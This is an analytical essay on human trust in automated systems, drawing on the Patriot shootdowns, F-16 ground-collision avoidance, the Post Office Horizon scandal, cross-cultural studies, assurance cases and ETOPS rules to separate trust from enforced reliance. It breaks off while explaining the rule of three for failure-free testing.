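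The machine made serious errors in both cases. Hawley counts the shootdowns as two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war. An ideal observer who knew only that record would give the next engagement a 10 in 13 chance of being correct, or about 77 percent. But no crew had that record beforehand, and a battery fires so rarely that its crew could hardly learn the error rate from experience.

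What the crews believed is harder to establish. Hawley says they "did what they had been trained to do", and that the command climate and widespread, mostly inaccurate beliefs about Patriot's reliability reinforced this training. Only the beliefs about reliability amount to trust, since following one's training shows obedience. Overtrust also explains the second shootdown less well than the first. The commanders had put the launchers on standby because they had begun to doubt the system, and the tactical director misjudged what his order would do. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would happen when the launchers became ready.

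According to Hawley, the Army's position before the war was that crews should trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Trainees qualified for duty by carrying out procedures correctly, and Hawley thinks this left the crews, like the algorithms, unable to cope with situations that nobody had prepared them for.

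The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director, because he could have aborted the missile in flight and had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight. If he is right, the Army proposed to punish an officer for being too slow to question a system that it had taught its crews not to question.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the Army had ignored his warnings for over a decade and he could be expected to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. The best support for his account is the board's criticism of the drills, because the board had no stake in his 1992 paper. His view that automation makes it harder to step in also fits a meta-analysis cited in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017). The meta-analysis found that a system's failure hurt performance most when the system had been carrying out actions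 itself.

Official policy required automated air defence systems to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley says that in practice it meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Lyons and colleagues say that airworthiness certification in civil aviation also relies heavily on a person, the remote pilot, to deal with risks in untested environments. This can become circular if the regulator approves a machine because a person is watching it, and that person then watches less carefully because the machine has been approved.

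After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot batteries in operations, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Army later accepted that Patriot isn't always right, added another check before the system fires, and taught trainees how to question its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short, and wrote that similar errors occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

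### A fighter that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too closely on a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to prevent this. The system stores a map of the terrain and continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it.

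Pilots had good reason to fear nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot has the situation under control. They often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted climb could spoil an attack, expose the aircraft to enemy fire or send it towards another aircraft in the formation. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every possible collision. This may reduce protection in a marginal case, but pilots who find a system a nuisance may stop using it and lose its protection altogether.

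Nhut Ho, the Air Force Research Laboratory psychologist Joseph Lyons and several colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system. In first-year results published in 2017, they reported that pilots generally accepted and trusted it while remaining healthily sceptical. The lives it had saved contributed to that trust, and pilots tended to blame faults on hardware problems. The researchers asked about stories and reputation as well as pilots' own experience. Few pilots will ever need saving, so most can learn about saves only from colleagues or the Air Force.

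The best-known save happened in 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 dived. The system pulled the aircraft up while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover. A recording later became public. The incident is much better evidence than most gossip, because the student was unconscious and couldn't have saved himself in time. If the pilot is awake when the system pulls up, she may have been about to act, so calling it a save is partly a guess.

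Interviews can't show how much the stories raised trust. Pilots may have come to trust the system because it didn't interfere on ordinary flights, and enjoyed telling the stories afterwards. The Air Force could install the system by order, but pilots also had evidence that it worked. Even the second-hand evidence was fairly reliable, because pilots notice nuisance activations, dramatic saves leave flight data, and crashes are investigated.

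The interviews also pointed to a possible danger. The pilot's display shows when an activation is approaching, and Ho, Lyons and their colleagues thought this cue might change how pilots fly. If pilots used the cue to judge how low they could go, for instance, their trust would make the system less trustworthy by Tate's definition, because they would no longer be using the system only as a last resort.

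### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Software faults made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, liable for the shortfalls. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison and others lost everything. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that some victims killed themselves.

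A subpostmaster who had counted her cash carefully, and knew that she hadn't taken any, had evidence against Horizon that nobody at head office had. But she couldn't inspect the software or easily find out about shortfalls at other branches. Many subpostmasters later said that Post Office helpline staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. Unlike F-16 pilots in the same squadron, who can compare experiences, each subpostmaster had only her own account, which sounded like an excuse.

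English law made her position worse. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had allowed prosecutors to use a computer record only if they could show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that provision in 1999, which left in place what Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes as a common law presumption that computers producing evidence were operating correctly at the time in question. A defendant can rebut this presumption with evidence of a fault. But the records that might have revealed Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, and the Post Office was bringing many of the prosecutions.

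The presumption can mislead a court even if computers nearly always work. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in a given month the software reports a false shortfall at one branch in a thousand, while a dishonest manager steals from one in a thousand. Leaving aside honest mistakes, there will be 20 reported shortfalls, and 10 of them will be false. The software is right about 99.9 percent of branches, but half the managers with reported shortfalls are innocent. If only one manager in 10,000 steals, there will be 11 reported shortfalls, and 10 of them will be false. The courts therefore needed to know how often a reported shortfall was real, rather than how reliable Horizon was in general.

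It isn't yet clear what everyone at the Post Office believed. Some managers probably thought that Horizon was sound and that its critics were thieves. But the police are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. Anyone who knew about the faults and concealed them did wrong, but not by trusting Horizon too much.

The Post Office required subpostmasters to make good the shortfalls that Horizon showed, and to sign off their accounts to keep trading. Some formally accepted Horizon's figures without trusting them, and signing accounts they believed to be wrong exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

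The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on how criminal courts in England and Wales should treat software. The call closed that April, and the official page still listed it as a closed call for evidence after the government that issued it left office in 2026. Reform needn't mean restoring the 1984 provision. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both that provision and the presumption that followed it were outdated.

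An earlier Post Office program, Capture, gives some reason to doubt that the old rule would have been enough. Some branches used this accounting software between 1992 and 2000, mostly while the 1984 provision was in force. Lloyd cites a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll that found Capture was also likely to have been faulty. By November 2026 a third conviction linked to it had gone to the appeal court, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. If the court quashes these convictions, that will suggest that making prosecutors vouch for a computer doesn't help much when their organisation trusts its own software or wants the court to trust it.

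The public inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first report in July 2025, on the scandal's effects on its victims. It had not published its final report by the end of November 2026. Williams had said in July that this was "still some months away". UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying a BBC report, gives the date as early 2027. The police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They hoped to have files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028, if they could recruit enough investigators. By the end of September 2026, about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation.

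### Whether trust can lie in rules

The Horizon case suggests an objection to the claim that trust belongs to people. Courts had to presume that a computer's output was correct unless somebody produced evidence against it, whatever the judge thought of computers. Many employees similarly have to act on a system's output or lose their jobs. If everyone must behave as though a system is reliable, their private opinions seem to make no difference, and we might say that the organisation's trust lies in its rules rather than in anybody's mind.

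Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed ten people in British defence and found that junior people, particularly in the army, tended to speak of complete and unquestioned trust, while pilots tended to trust a system only as far as they could control it themselves. Ten interviews can't establish that pattern, and junior soldiers weren't the only ones who spoke of trusting on instruction. A man who had spent 23 years in the Air Force and had worked as a software engineer and a regulator mentioned the chain of command and then said, "I trust something because I'm told to." Elsewhere in the interview he said that trust depends on whether a system is safe, available and secure.

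Lee and See's review also partly supports the objection. Trust tends to matter less in stable hierarchies that run on procedures, because the procedures leave people less uncertain about what others will do.

Rules like these produce *enforced reliance*, which means relying on a system because an organisation requires it, whatever one thinks of the system. For example, the subpostmaster who signed a false balance acted on Horizon's figures even though she was sure they were wrong. If her trust consisted in following the rule, we would have to say that she trusted Horizon as much as a colleague who signed without a second thought. That would ignore the most important difference between them, which is that she disbelieved the figures.

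Reliance and trust can also change at different times, because an order can end reliance within hours, while people change their minds more slowly and for other reasons. When the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, the batteries stopped firing immediately, but some of the crews may have trusted Patriot as much that evening as they had that morning.

An organisation can order an operator to watch a screen, but it can't so easily make her look closely or tell her in advance which odd-looking track to doubt. Lee and See say that trust guides people in situations that procedures can't cover. The tactical director had a few moments in which he could have aborted the missile, and whether he did depended partly on what he believed about the track and the launchers.

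A legal presumption has even less to do with trust than a workplace rule does. Jurors can presume that a defendant is innocent without believing it, because the presumption only settles which side has to prove its case. The presumption that computer records are correct works in the same way. The two presumptions conflicted in the Horizon trials, because the prosecution had to prove that the money was missing, but the computer record of the shortfall counted as correct until the defendant could show a fault.

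Usage figures from an organisation with strict rules are weak evidence of trust. If a hospital requires its doctors to consult a diagnostic program for every patient, its records will show perfect reliance whether or not the doctors trust it. A researcher would learn more from what the doctors do when the rule doesn't apply, or from how often they look for reasons to overrule the program.

People often write a rule because they trust the machine to be good enough, but the rule can outlast their trust. Courts were still applying the presumption about computers long after 1999, and would have had to keep applying it even if everyone who had supported it had changed their minds.

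A harder version of the objection is that the organisation itself trusts the machine. Hawley writes that the Army trusted Patriot naively, and he doesn't seem to mean just that most soldiers did. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have beliefs of their own. If they can, armies and post offices can trust a machine, just as the people in them can. The original claim would then need a small amendment to include organisations, but trust still wouldn't be a property of the machine.

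A rule that operators must rely on a system can also lead them to trust it. An operator who has spent months accepting the system's output in drills may come to believe that it is always right, especially if her superiors talk as though it is. Hawley seems to think this happened to the Patriot crews. If the rule caused their belief, the two must be different things.

The difference affects what an organisation should do to prevent the next accident. Crews who believe a system can't be wrong need training in which they see it make mistakes. That would not have helped the subpostmasters, who already knew Horizon made mistakes. They needed access to Fujitsu's records and a way to dispute a shortfall without paying it first.

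## How national and professional cultures shape trust

Soldiers learn habits of trust from their country, their trade and their generation, and these habits don't change as quickly as an army's rules can. Lee and See define culture as a set of social norms and expectations that reflect shared educational and life experiences. By this definition, a nation such as Japan has a culture, and so does a distinct group of workers such as airline pilots.

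Culture could affect trust in a machine in at least three ways. It could set a person's initial level of trust, like the ideal observer's prior. It could change how she interprets the machine's behavior, for instance if the people around her treat every error as a sign of bad faith. Or it could teach her to defer to authority, so that she follows a machine her superiors have approved regardless of how well she expects it to perform.

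Culture could affect people's initial trust, how they interpret evidence, or how much they defer, and we can partly tell these explanations apart. If culture affects only initial trust, the trust of two groups who watch the same machine should converge over time. If it affects how they interpret evidence, the gap would last, as it does in Guo and Yang's model when some people give failures extra weight. Deference would affect what people do more than the trust they report.

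### Trust in strangers in Japan and America

Much of the cross-national evidence Lee and See draw on is about trust in other people. Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans. The Americans trusted other people in general more and considered reputation more important. The Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations.

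Yamagishi and Yamagishi tentatively explained the gap by the long-term relationships common in Japanese business. Partners cooperate because they would lose too much by cheating, so they have less need to trust strangers. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe tested part of this theory in two experiments, reported in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. Uncertainty made people commit to particular partners, but people who trusted others a great deal did this less often. These results support the proposed mechanism but don't show that it caused the difference between the two countries.

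The difference may not have lasted either. In *General Trust in a Changing Society*, Jagodzinski, Duelmer and colleagues (2019) compared decades of Japanese and American answers to the question of whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. The American survey also allowed "it depends", so they counted those answers first as trust and then as distrust, which gave a higher and a lower American figure. Japanese trust rose from 1978 to 1993, when it exceeded both American figures. It then fell, but by 2013 it exceeded both again. Long-term employment for regular workers changed little over these years, so it can't easily explain the rise and fall. Jagodzinski and colleagues found that more educated people were more trusting, and they suspect that Japan's economic troubles lowered trust after 1990.

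This was a single question, whereas the 1994 questionnaire had 30, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But if a country's average can change this much in fifteen years, researchers shouldn't treat it as a fixed national trait.

It is also unclear what this implies about machines. The 1994 questionnaire defined trust as an "expectation of goodwill and benign intent", according to UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, and its sections cover topics such as honesty, reputation and caution in dealing with others. Someone can distrust most strangers and still use a lift without worrying. McGrath's results also suggested that trust in people matters little when the only question is whether a machine works.

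Lee and See cite a study in which differences in social trust between countries accounted for over 64 percent of the variance in internet adoption. But rich people tend to be more trusting than poor people, and rich countries could afford the internet sooner. Wealth could therefore explain the link even if trusting people were no keener on computers than anyone else.

Trust can also differ between neighbouring countries. In a study of online shopping that Lee and See describe, consumers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a website with a simple design. When the design was complex, the Finns were the most wary and the Icelanders the most trusting.

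### Pilots from twelve nations

Airline pilots are a good test of national culture because they do much the same job with similar machines in different countries. Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997), in *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, surveyed 5,879 pilots from 12 nations about cockpit automation. Among pilots who flew automated aircraft, agreement with 11 statements differed between nations by an average of 53 percent. The largest differences were in preference and enthusiasm for automation. The range across nations was on average four times the range across airlines within a nation, and roughly six times the range between pilots of standard and automated aircraft.

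Those ratios somewhat exaggerate the importance of nationality, because a range tends to grow with the number of groups. If we draw 12 values at random from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest will on average be nearly three times the gap between two values drawn from the same curve. So comparing 12 nations with two types of aircraft would produce a ratio of almost three even if nations varied no more than aircraft types did, though a ratio of six is still well above that.

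The survey is therefore good evidence that pilots' attitudes to automation differed by country. It is weaker evidence about trust, because a pilot can expect the autopilot to work perfectly and still prefer to fly by hand. It also can't separate national culture from other differences between countries, such as how airlines recruit pilots and how much pilots flew before they first used an autopilot.

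Airlines with multinational crews still see national differences as a practical problem. In *Cockpit Culture Clash*, Pierobon (2026) argues that crew resource management training, which teaches crews to communicate and make decisions together, should build a professional culture that overrides national norms. The 1997 results suggest that this would be difficult, since those pilots all shared a profession already.

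### The same simulation in three countries

Surveys can't show how people from different countries respond to the same machine. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 120 students at one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

The United States, Taiwan and Turkey were chosen to represent three types of culture. In a *dignity* culture, such as the American one, people's self-worth comes from within, and they trust others until they have a reason not to. In a *face* culture, such as Taiwan's, self-worth depends on other people's opinions within a stable hierarchy. In an *honour* culture, such as Turkey's, people have to defend their reputation in a less stable hierarchy and are slow to trust.

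Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone arrived at its destination, an automated target finder gave a red, yellow or green signal, depending on how likely a target was. With red and yellow signals, it also drew a box around the suspected target. The student could attack, decline to attack, or first wait three seconds for a sharper picture. Red and green signals were right 80 percent of the time. Yellow signals were right 80 percent of the time for some students and only 20 percent for others.

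Before the task, students rated their general trust in automation from 1 to 5. The Americans averaged 3.69, the Taiwanese 3.48 and the Turks 3.26, as Chien had predicted. But the gap between Americans and Turks came mostly from questions about process, or how automation works, on which they averaged 4.02 and 3.07. On questions about performance they averaged 3.58 and 3.53, so the two groups apparently had similar expectations of how well automation would perform.

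Nationality explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in how often students agreed with the target finder's red and yellow signals, which was not significant. The target finder's reliability explained about 77 percent, but some of that has little to do with trust, because students could often see that a yellow box was in the wrong place.

The Turkish students trusted the target finder least but also checked it least. They asked for the sharper picture 42 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the Americans and 51 percent for the Taiwanese. On the decision after the target finder's first error, they wrongly followed it 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 and 34 percent for the other two groups. Chien had predicted that people from honour cultures would monitor automation more closely than Americans. Chien and colleagues describe the results in their abstract as consistent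 with ten cultural hypotheses, but they accept in the discussion that this one failed, along with at least two others.

The Turkish students may simply have found the task harder. They used a computer for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. A student struggling to keep five drones on course has less time to wait for better pictures, even if she has little trust in the target finder. The experiment included only one university per country, so it can't separate cultural differences from other differences between the three groups of students.

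### Deference or good judgement

The same students also used an automated planner that proposed a detour when it predicted danger to a drone. In one version, students could accept the detour by pressing a button, but the screen didn't show the danger or the new path beforehand. Another version also marked the danger on the screen. *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

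When students couldn't see the reason for a planner's detours, the Taiwanese accepted an average of 11.25, about twice the American and Turkish average of 5.47. When the screen marked the danger, acceptance no longer differed significantly among the three countries. Taiwanese students trusted the unexplained planner about as much as the Americans did, so something other than trust seems to have made them accept more of its advice.

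Chien and colleagues think the Taiwanese deferred to the planner as an authority, and call this automation bias. They expected deference from face cultures partly because such cultures have high *power distance*, meaning that people accept unequal power and follow instructions from above. But on the published scale in the 2018 paper, Turkey scores 66 for power distance and Taiwan 58. If power distance caused the deference, the Turkish students should have accepted at least as many detours as the Taiwanese.

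Accepting the advice was also a good policy. The system detected conflicts with 90 percent reliability, and its detours always avoided the danger. Chien and colleagues say that accepting every detour would have prevented all damage from conflicts between drones, though a few detours would have been unnecessary. The Taiwanese came closest to this, so it seems odd to call only their behaviour a bias. The Americans and Turks showed disuse, because they rejected help that they could have used.

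The link between trust and acceptance also seemed to vary by country, though it may be equally strong in all three. When the planner didn't show its reasons, the correlation was 0.44 among the Turks, 0.27 among the Americans and 0.17 among the Taiwanese. Chien and colleagues conclude that trust strongly influenced the Turkish students and had no effect on the Taiwanese. But each figure comes from about 30 people who did two sessions each, and the difference between 0.44 and 0.17 isn't statistically significant even if we count every session as a separate person.

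### Mill operators, pilots and cadets

Lee and See's definition of culture also covers groups of workers. They cite Shoshana Zuboff's study of operators adapting to computerised manufacturing, published in 1988. Some mill operators rejected automation, but operators who had already worked with computer systems developed a culture of greater trust and acceptance.

In Zuboff's account, trust began with trial and error, grew with understanding of how the technology worked, and ended in a leap of faith. In Muir and Moray's milk plant experiment, faith seemed to come first, although that order did not replicate. If the difference is real, one reason may be that participants in an experiment have to start using the machine at once and might assume the experimenters know what they're doing. A mill operator with years of experience has another way of doing the job and can wait for evidence.

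Victor Riley compared pilots with students in 1996. Lee and See report that the pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more. They attribute this to culture, but pilots could learn to trust automation from their own flights, without any influence from colleagues. The comparison also can't rule out that people who dislike automation avoid becoming pilots.

A better test would use people who have joined a profession but have little experience of its machines. Pak and colleagues came close to this by surveying 53 cadets at the US Military Academy, 59 civilian students of about the same age and 36 older adults averaging about 70 years old. Everyone read 16 short stories about consumer technology, such as a weather radio, automatic bill payment or a pacemaker, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust it.

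The students' average trust rating was 5.6 when the technology worked well and 3.5 when it worked badly. The cadets' averages were 4.5 and 4.8, and the older adults' were 5.0 and 4.9, so neither group's trust depended significantly on how well the technology worked. Pak and colleagues suggest that the cadets had learned to treat automation as a teammate, in an organisation that requires them to trust teammates and superiors.

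But the cadets rated automation that only supplied information at 5.8 and automation that acted or made decisions at 3.5, while the students rated the two kinds about equally. A general habit of deference wouldn't produce that pattern. The stories also paired different products with good and bad performance, so a cadet who liked weather radios more than spelling correction might seem not to care about reliability. And the cadets had chosen the academy, so they may have differed from other students before they arrived.

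### Age and the man who changes his own oil

Pak's findings on older adults fit poorly with MITRE's example of the teenager and the older man with the self-parking car. The older adults rated automation in transport 6.3 on average, compared with 5.0 for the students and 4.6 for the cadets. The stories included automatic braking, blind-spot alerts and satellite navigation, though none was about parking. Pak and colleagues suggest that older people welcome such aids because they help them keep driving and stay independent. If so, their ratings may partly reflect how much they want the technology to work.

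Dikmen and Burns found the opposite in their survey of Tesla drivers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Tesla drivers were rating a system they could use, while Pak's participants read about someone else's. The effect of age on trust also varied by technology. The older adults rated health technology at only 3.8, lower than the cadets did. Pak and colleagues think older people use such devices more and may know their limitations better.

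The older man MITRE describes is also a mechanic. His doubts about self-parking cars might come from knowing how often car parts fail, and a teenager who repairs cars might share them. Even if older people did trust these cars less, a single survey couldn't show whether people grow warier with age or this generation was always wary.

### What a country's score can't show

Surveys of trust in AI now cover many countries, including 47 in one that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025. Two countries whose people have the same attitudes can score differently in such surveys for several reasons, so the scores may not rank countries accurately by trust.

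Translation can make it harder to compare trust across countries. The German word *Vertrauen*, for example, can mean either "trust" or "confidence", so a question that separates the two in English may not do so in German. Researchers can test whether answers to the same questions correlate in each language. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation*, tested their questionnaire on American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples and concluded that it measured trust reliably in all of them.

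A measure of trust can be reliable within each country and still give misleading comparisons between countries. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high will correctly show that Tuesday was warmer than Monday, but it can't show whether one town is warmer than another that has an accurate thermometer. To compare national averages, researchers need evidence that people with equal trust give equal answers in every language. For instance, if people in one country avoid low scores out of politeness, that country will look more trusting than it is.

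People can also interpret the same survey question differently. Jagodzinski and colleagues cite a British study in which only a minority of those asked about "most people" were thinking of people in general. "AI" is at least as vague. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70 percent of people trust chatbots and 30 percent trust software that decides claims for welfare benefits. If three-quarters of respondents in the first country think of chatbots and the rest think of benefits software, 60 percent will say they trust AI. If the proportions are reversed in the second country, only 40 percent will say so, even though trust in each kind of system is the same in both countries.

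Institutions also affect trust. Someone whose country has a strict regulator and courts that quickly correct errors may reasonably trust a program more than someone who would have no remedy if it failed. Their trust ratings would then reflect their different situations, and both could be right.

A higher score on a trust survey isn't necessarily better. A country where 80 percent of people trust AI might have well-calibrated trust, or it might have many people who will follow bad advice. To tell which, researchers would need to know how well the systems people use there perform, which an opinion survey doesn't measure.

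National averages are also weak predictors of an individual's trust. Chien and colleagues' published statistics for initial trust imply that nationality explained about 8 percent of the variation between students, with the other 92 percent lying within countries. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen American would have had a higher score than a randomly chosen Turk about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the countries did not differ. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions*, also found that differences between individuals significantly affected trust in all three countries.

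This is a reason to doubt the 2018 paper's recommendation to design special training for people from honour cultures, with more theory and longer practice. Many Turkish operators wouldn't need it, and some American ones would. Instructors can instead watch how each trainee checks the automation and responds to its errors, and give extra practice to those who do it badly.

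## How engineers and regulators give others grounds for trust

Most people who have to decide whether to trust an automated system can't watch it work, as a trainee can, or watch someone learn to use it, as an instructor can. A regulator has to rule on an aircraft before it carries passengers, and the passengers board without knowing how its engineers tested it. Both depend on evidence that somebody else collected. Tate thinks that whoever collects it should first ask whose trust is needed.

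### Different evidence for different people

Tate describes what several groups want to know about a product such as a self-driving car. The company that sells it needs to know that it will make money and won't bring ruinous lawsuits. Buyers want it to be safe and worth the price. Regulators need evidence that it meets laws and standards, and the public wants to know that it won't harm people who never bought one. The same information rarely serves all of them. A dashboard explanation might help a driver decide when to take the wheel, but it would do little to help a regulator decide whether to allow the car on the road.

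Certifiers have the hardest job when software learns. A user only has to decide whether to rely on the system today, but a certifier, as Lyons and colleagues point out, has to argue from evidence that it will always behave as intended.

The return of the Boeing 737 Max in December 2020 shows how much the evidence can vary. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. Koenig (2020), in *Boeing 737 Max returns to U.S. skies with first passenger flight*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, let airlines fly the aircraft again if they made certain changes and gave pilots extra training, some of it in a simulator.

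Passengers got a different kind of evidence when the president of American Airlines joined the first flight. The head of the FAA, a former airline pilot, had also flown the aircraft himself and said he would put his family on it. These actions don't show how the new software handles a bad sensor, but they give some evidence to a passenger who couldn't follow the engineering, because both men had access to people who could. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they would have refused to fly if they had doubts, and an airline president with a fleet of grounded aircraft has strong reasons to fly anyway.

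Some relatives of the dead were not persuaded and complained that Boeing was withholding documents about the design. Zipporah Kuria, whose father died in the second crash, pointed to a Senate committee report that Boeing representatives had coached the FAA test pilots who were reviewing the changes. If that is right, the FAA's approval is weaker evidence for everyone who relies on it, and having executives on board does not make up for that.

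American Airlines let wary customers change flights, but The Points Guy quoted a passenger on the first flight who had not noticed the aircraft type when he booked. He said he would have taken an earlier flight if he had known. An analyst who measured trust by counting passengers would have wrongly counted him as someone who trusted the aircraft.

Putting a pilot on board is a more substantial way to win over the public. In a survey cited by the National Research Council, this raised support for autonomous passenger aircraft from 8 to 77 percent. Wollert also found that most of 157 people surveyed would be uncomfortable on a fully autonomous aircraft. But the pilot is part of the system, so the regulator needs evidence about the pilot too. The National Research Council warns that operators who lose practice can be reluctant to take over even from automation that is clearly failing.

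### A small assurance case

Tate compares AI today to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. He recommends the assurance case, which sets out a claim about a system, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step.

Suppose a chemical plant wants permission to leave a tank unattended at night while an automatic controller fills it. Its assurance case might be:

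- **Claim:** The tank will overflow less than once in a hundred years on average.
- **Argument:** The tank overflows only if the controller overfills it and a float switch, which should stop the pump when the liquid gets too high, also fails. The controller overfills the tank about once a year, and the switch fails less than once in every hundred times it is needed.
- **Evidence:** The plant's logs record ten overfills in ten years. The switch worked in all 300 of its tests.

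An inspector who reads this can see which claims to challenge. She might ask whether the technicians tested the switch in water, although the tank holds a syrup that could make it stick. If the syrup could also jam the controller's level sensor, both devices might fail together, and the plant should not have multiplied their failure rates. She might also visit at night and find that the staff have wedged the switch open because it keeps stopping the pump. No test of the switch would reveal the wedge, but the wedge would invalidate the case and, by Tate's criteria, make the system less trustworthy.

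This case is meant for the inspector. The night operator needs to know what to do when the switch stops the pump, and people who live downstream may care less about how often the tank overflows than about what is in it. Tate also thinks each decision needs its own case. The evidence that justifies trying a system on a test range, where nobody else is around, won't justify putting it into service.

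Assurance cases help testers decide what to test. If the plant's argument depends on the float switch, engineers should test the switch in syrup, because a thousand more runs of the controller in good conditions would add little. Tate would replace general demands for transparency and trust with specific ones that name the stakeholder, the claim, the evidence and how confident the stakeholder needs to be.

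### How twin-engined aircraft earned longer routes

MITRE and the National Research Council both take their idea of gradually relaxing a system's restrictions from the rules for extended flights by twin-engine airliners, usually called ETOPS. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so the rules limit how far from an airport it may fly.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) gives the history of limits on how far aircraft may fly from an airport. In 1936 an airline with twin-engined aircraft had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along its route. From 1953, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at their speed with one engine out. The FAA exempted three-engined aircraft in 1964. As jet engines became more reliable, it let twin-engined aircraft fly up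 to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 minutes away in 1988.

Longer limits required better evidence about both the aircraft type and the airline. The engine standards below are the current ones from the FAA's *Appendix K to Part 25*, and are based on how often engines shut down in flight on aircraft of that type worldwide. The airline experience requirements are from the original rules.

| Distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
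|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 minutes | No special standard | None |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 12 more months, flying 120-minute routes |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | Mostly approved for particular regions |

The type also needs a record of at least 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA can accept fewer if another aircraft provides relevant experience. When an engine shuts down, the manufacturer normally has to find the cause and show that the problem has been corrected, unless the type's record is already good enough. Each airline needs separate approval to fly the routes, and must show that it can maintain the aircraft, train its crews and plan for diversions. This is close to Tate's view that trustworthiness depends on the people who use a system.

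So far this fits the analogy well, but most airlines that gained approval after the late 1980s took an accelerated route, which didn't require experience with that combination of aircraft and engine. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an airline can gain approval this way in six months by showing that it has sound procedures and is committed to them. Manufacturers also have a faster route, called Early ETOPS, in which they correct problems known from their earlier aircraft, design the engine to meet the shutdown standard, and fly test diversions of the maximum length.

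Engineers and regulators learned from the first aircraft types which designs and procedures prevent engine shutdowns. They could then argue that a new type would be reliable because it used the same ones, so the FAA didn't have to rely only on watching each aircraft and letting it fly a little farther every year. An autonomous system could gain authority in the same way only if its engineers understood why earlier systems had succeeded. Without that understanding, regulators would have to start again with each new system, even if the earlier ones had a good record.

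Crews divert for reasons other than engine failure, including fires, sick passengers and loss of cabin pressure, and a third engine doesn't help with any of these. On one manufacturer's aircraft, 33 of the 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. The ETOPS rule for twins drew attention to dangers that aircraft with more engines also faced, and the FAA eventually applied many of its requirements to three- and four-engined passenger aircraft on the most remote routes.

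Engines are fairly easy to trust by stages because everyone can agree on whether one has shut down, and an hour of cruising over Kansas is good evidence of how an engine will perform over the Atlantic. An autonomous system's record in ten thousand easy situations may be very weak evidence of how it will handle hard ones. The National Research Council noted that certifiers of adaptive systems had not yet identified suitable measures of reliability, so they could not have filled in the middle column of the table.

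### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to show that a system rarely fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably possible. For large *n* the answer is very close to

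3 ÷ *n*.

If a device passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The chemical plant's float switch worked in all 300 tests, so its bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. The ideal observer, starting from a uniform prior, gets almost the same number.

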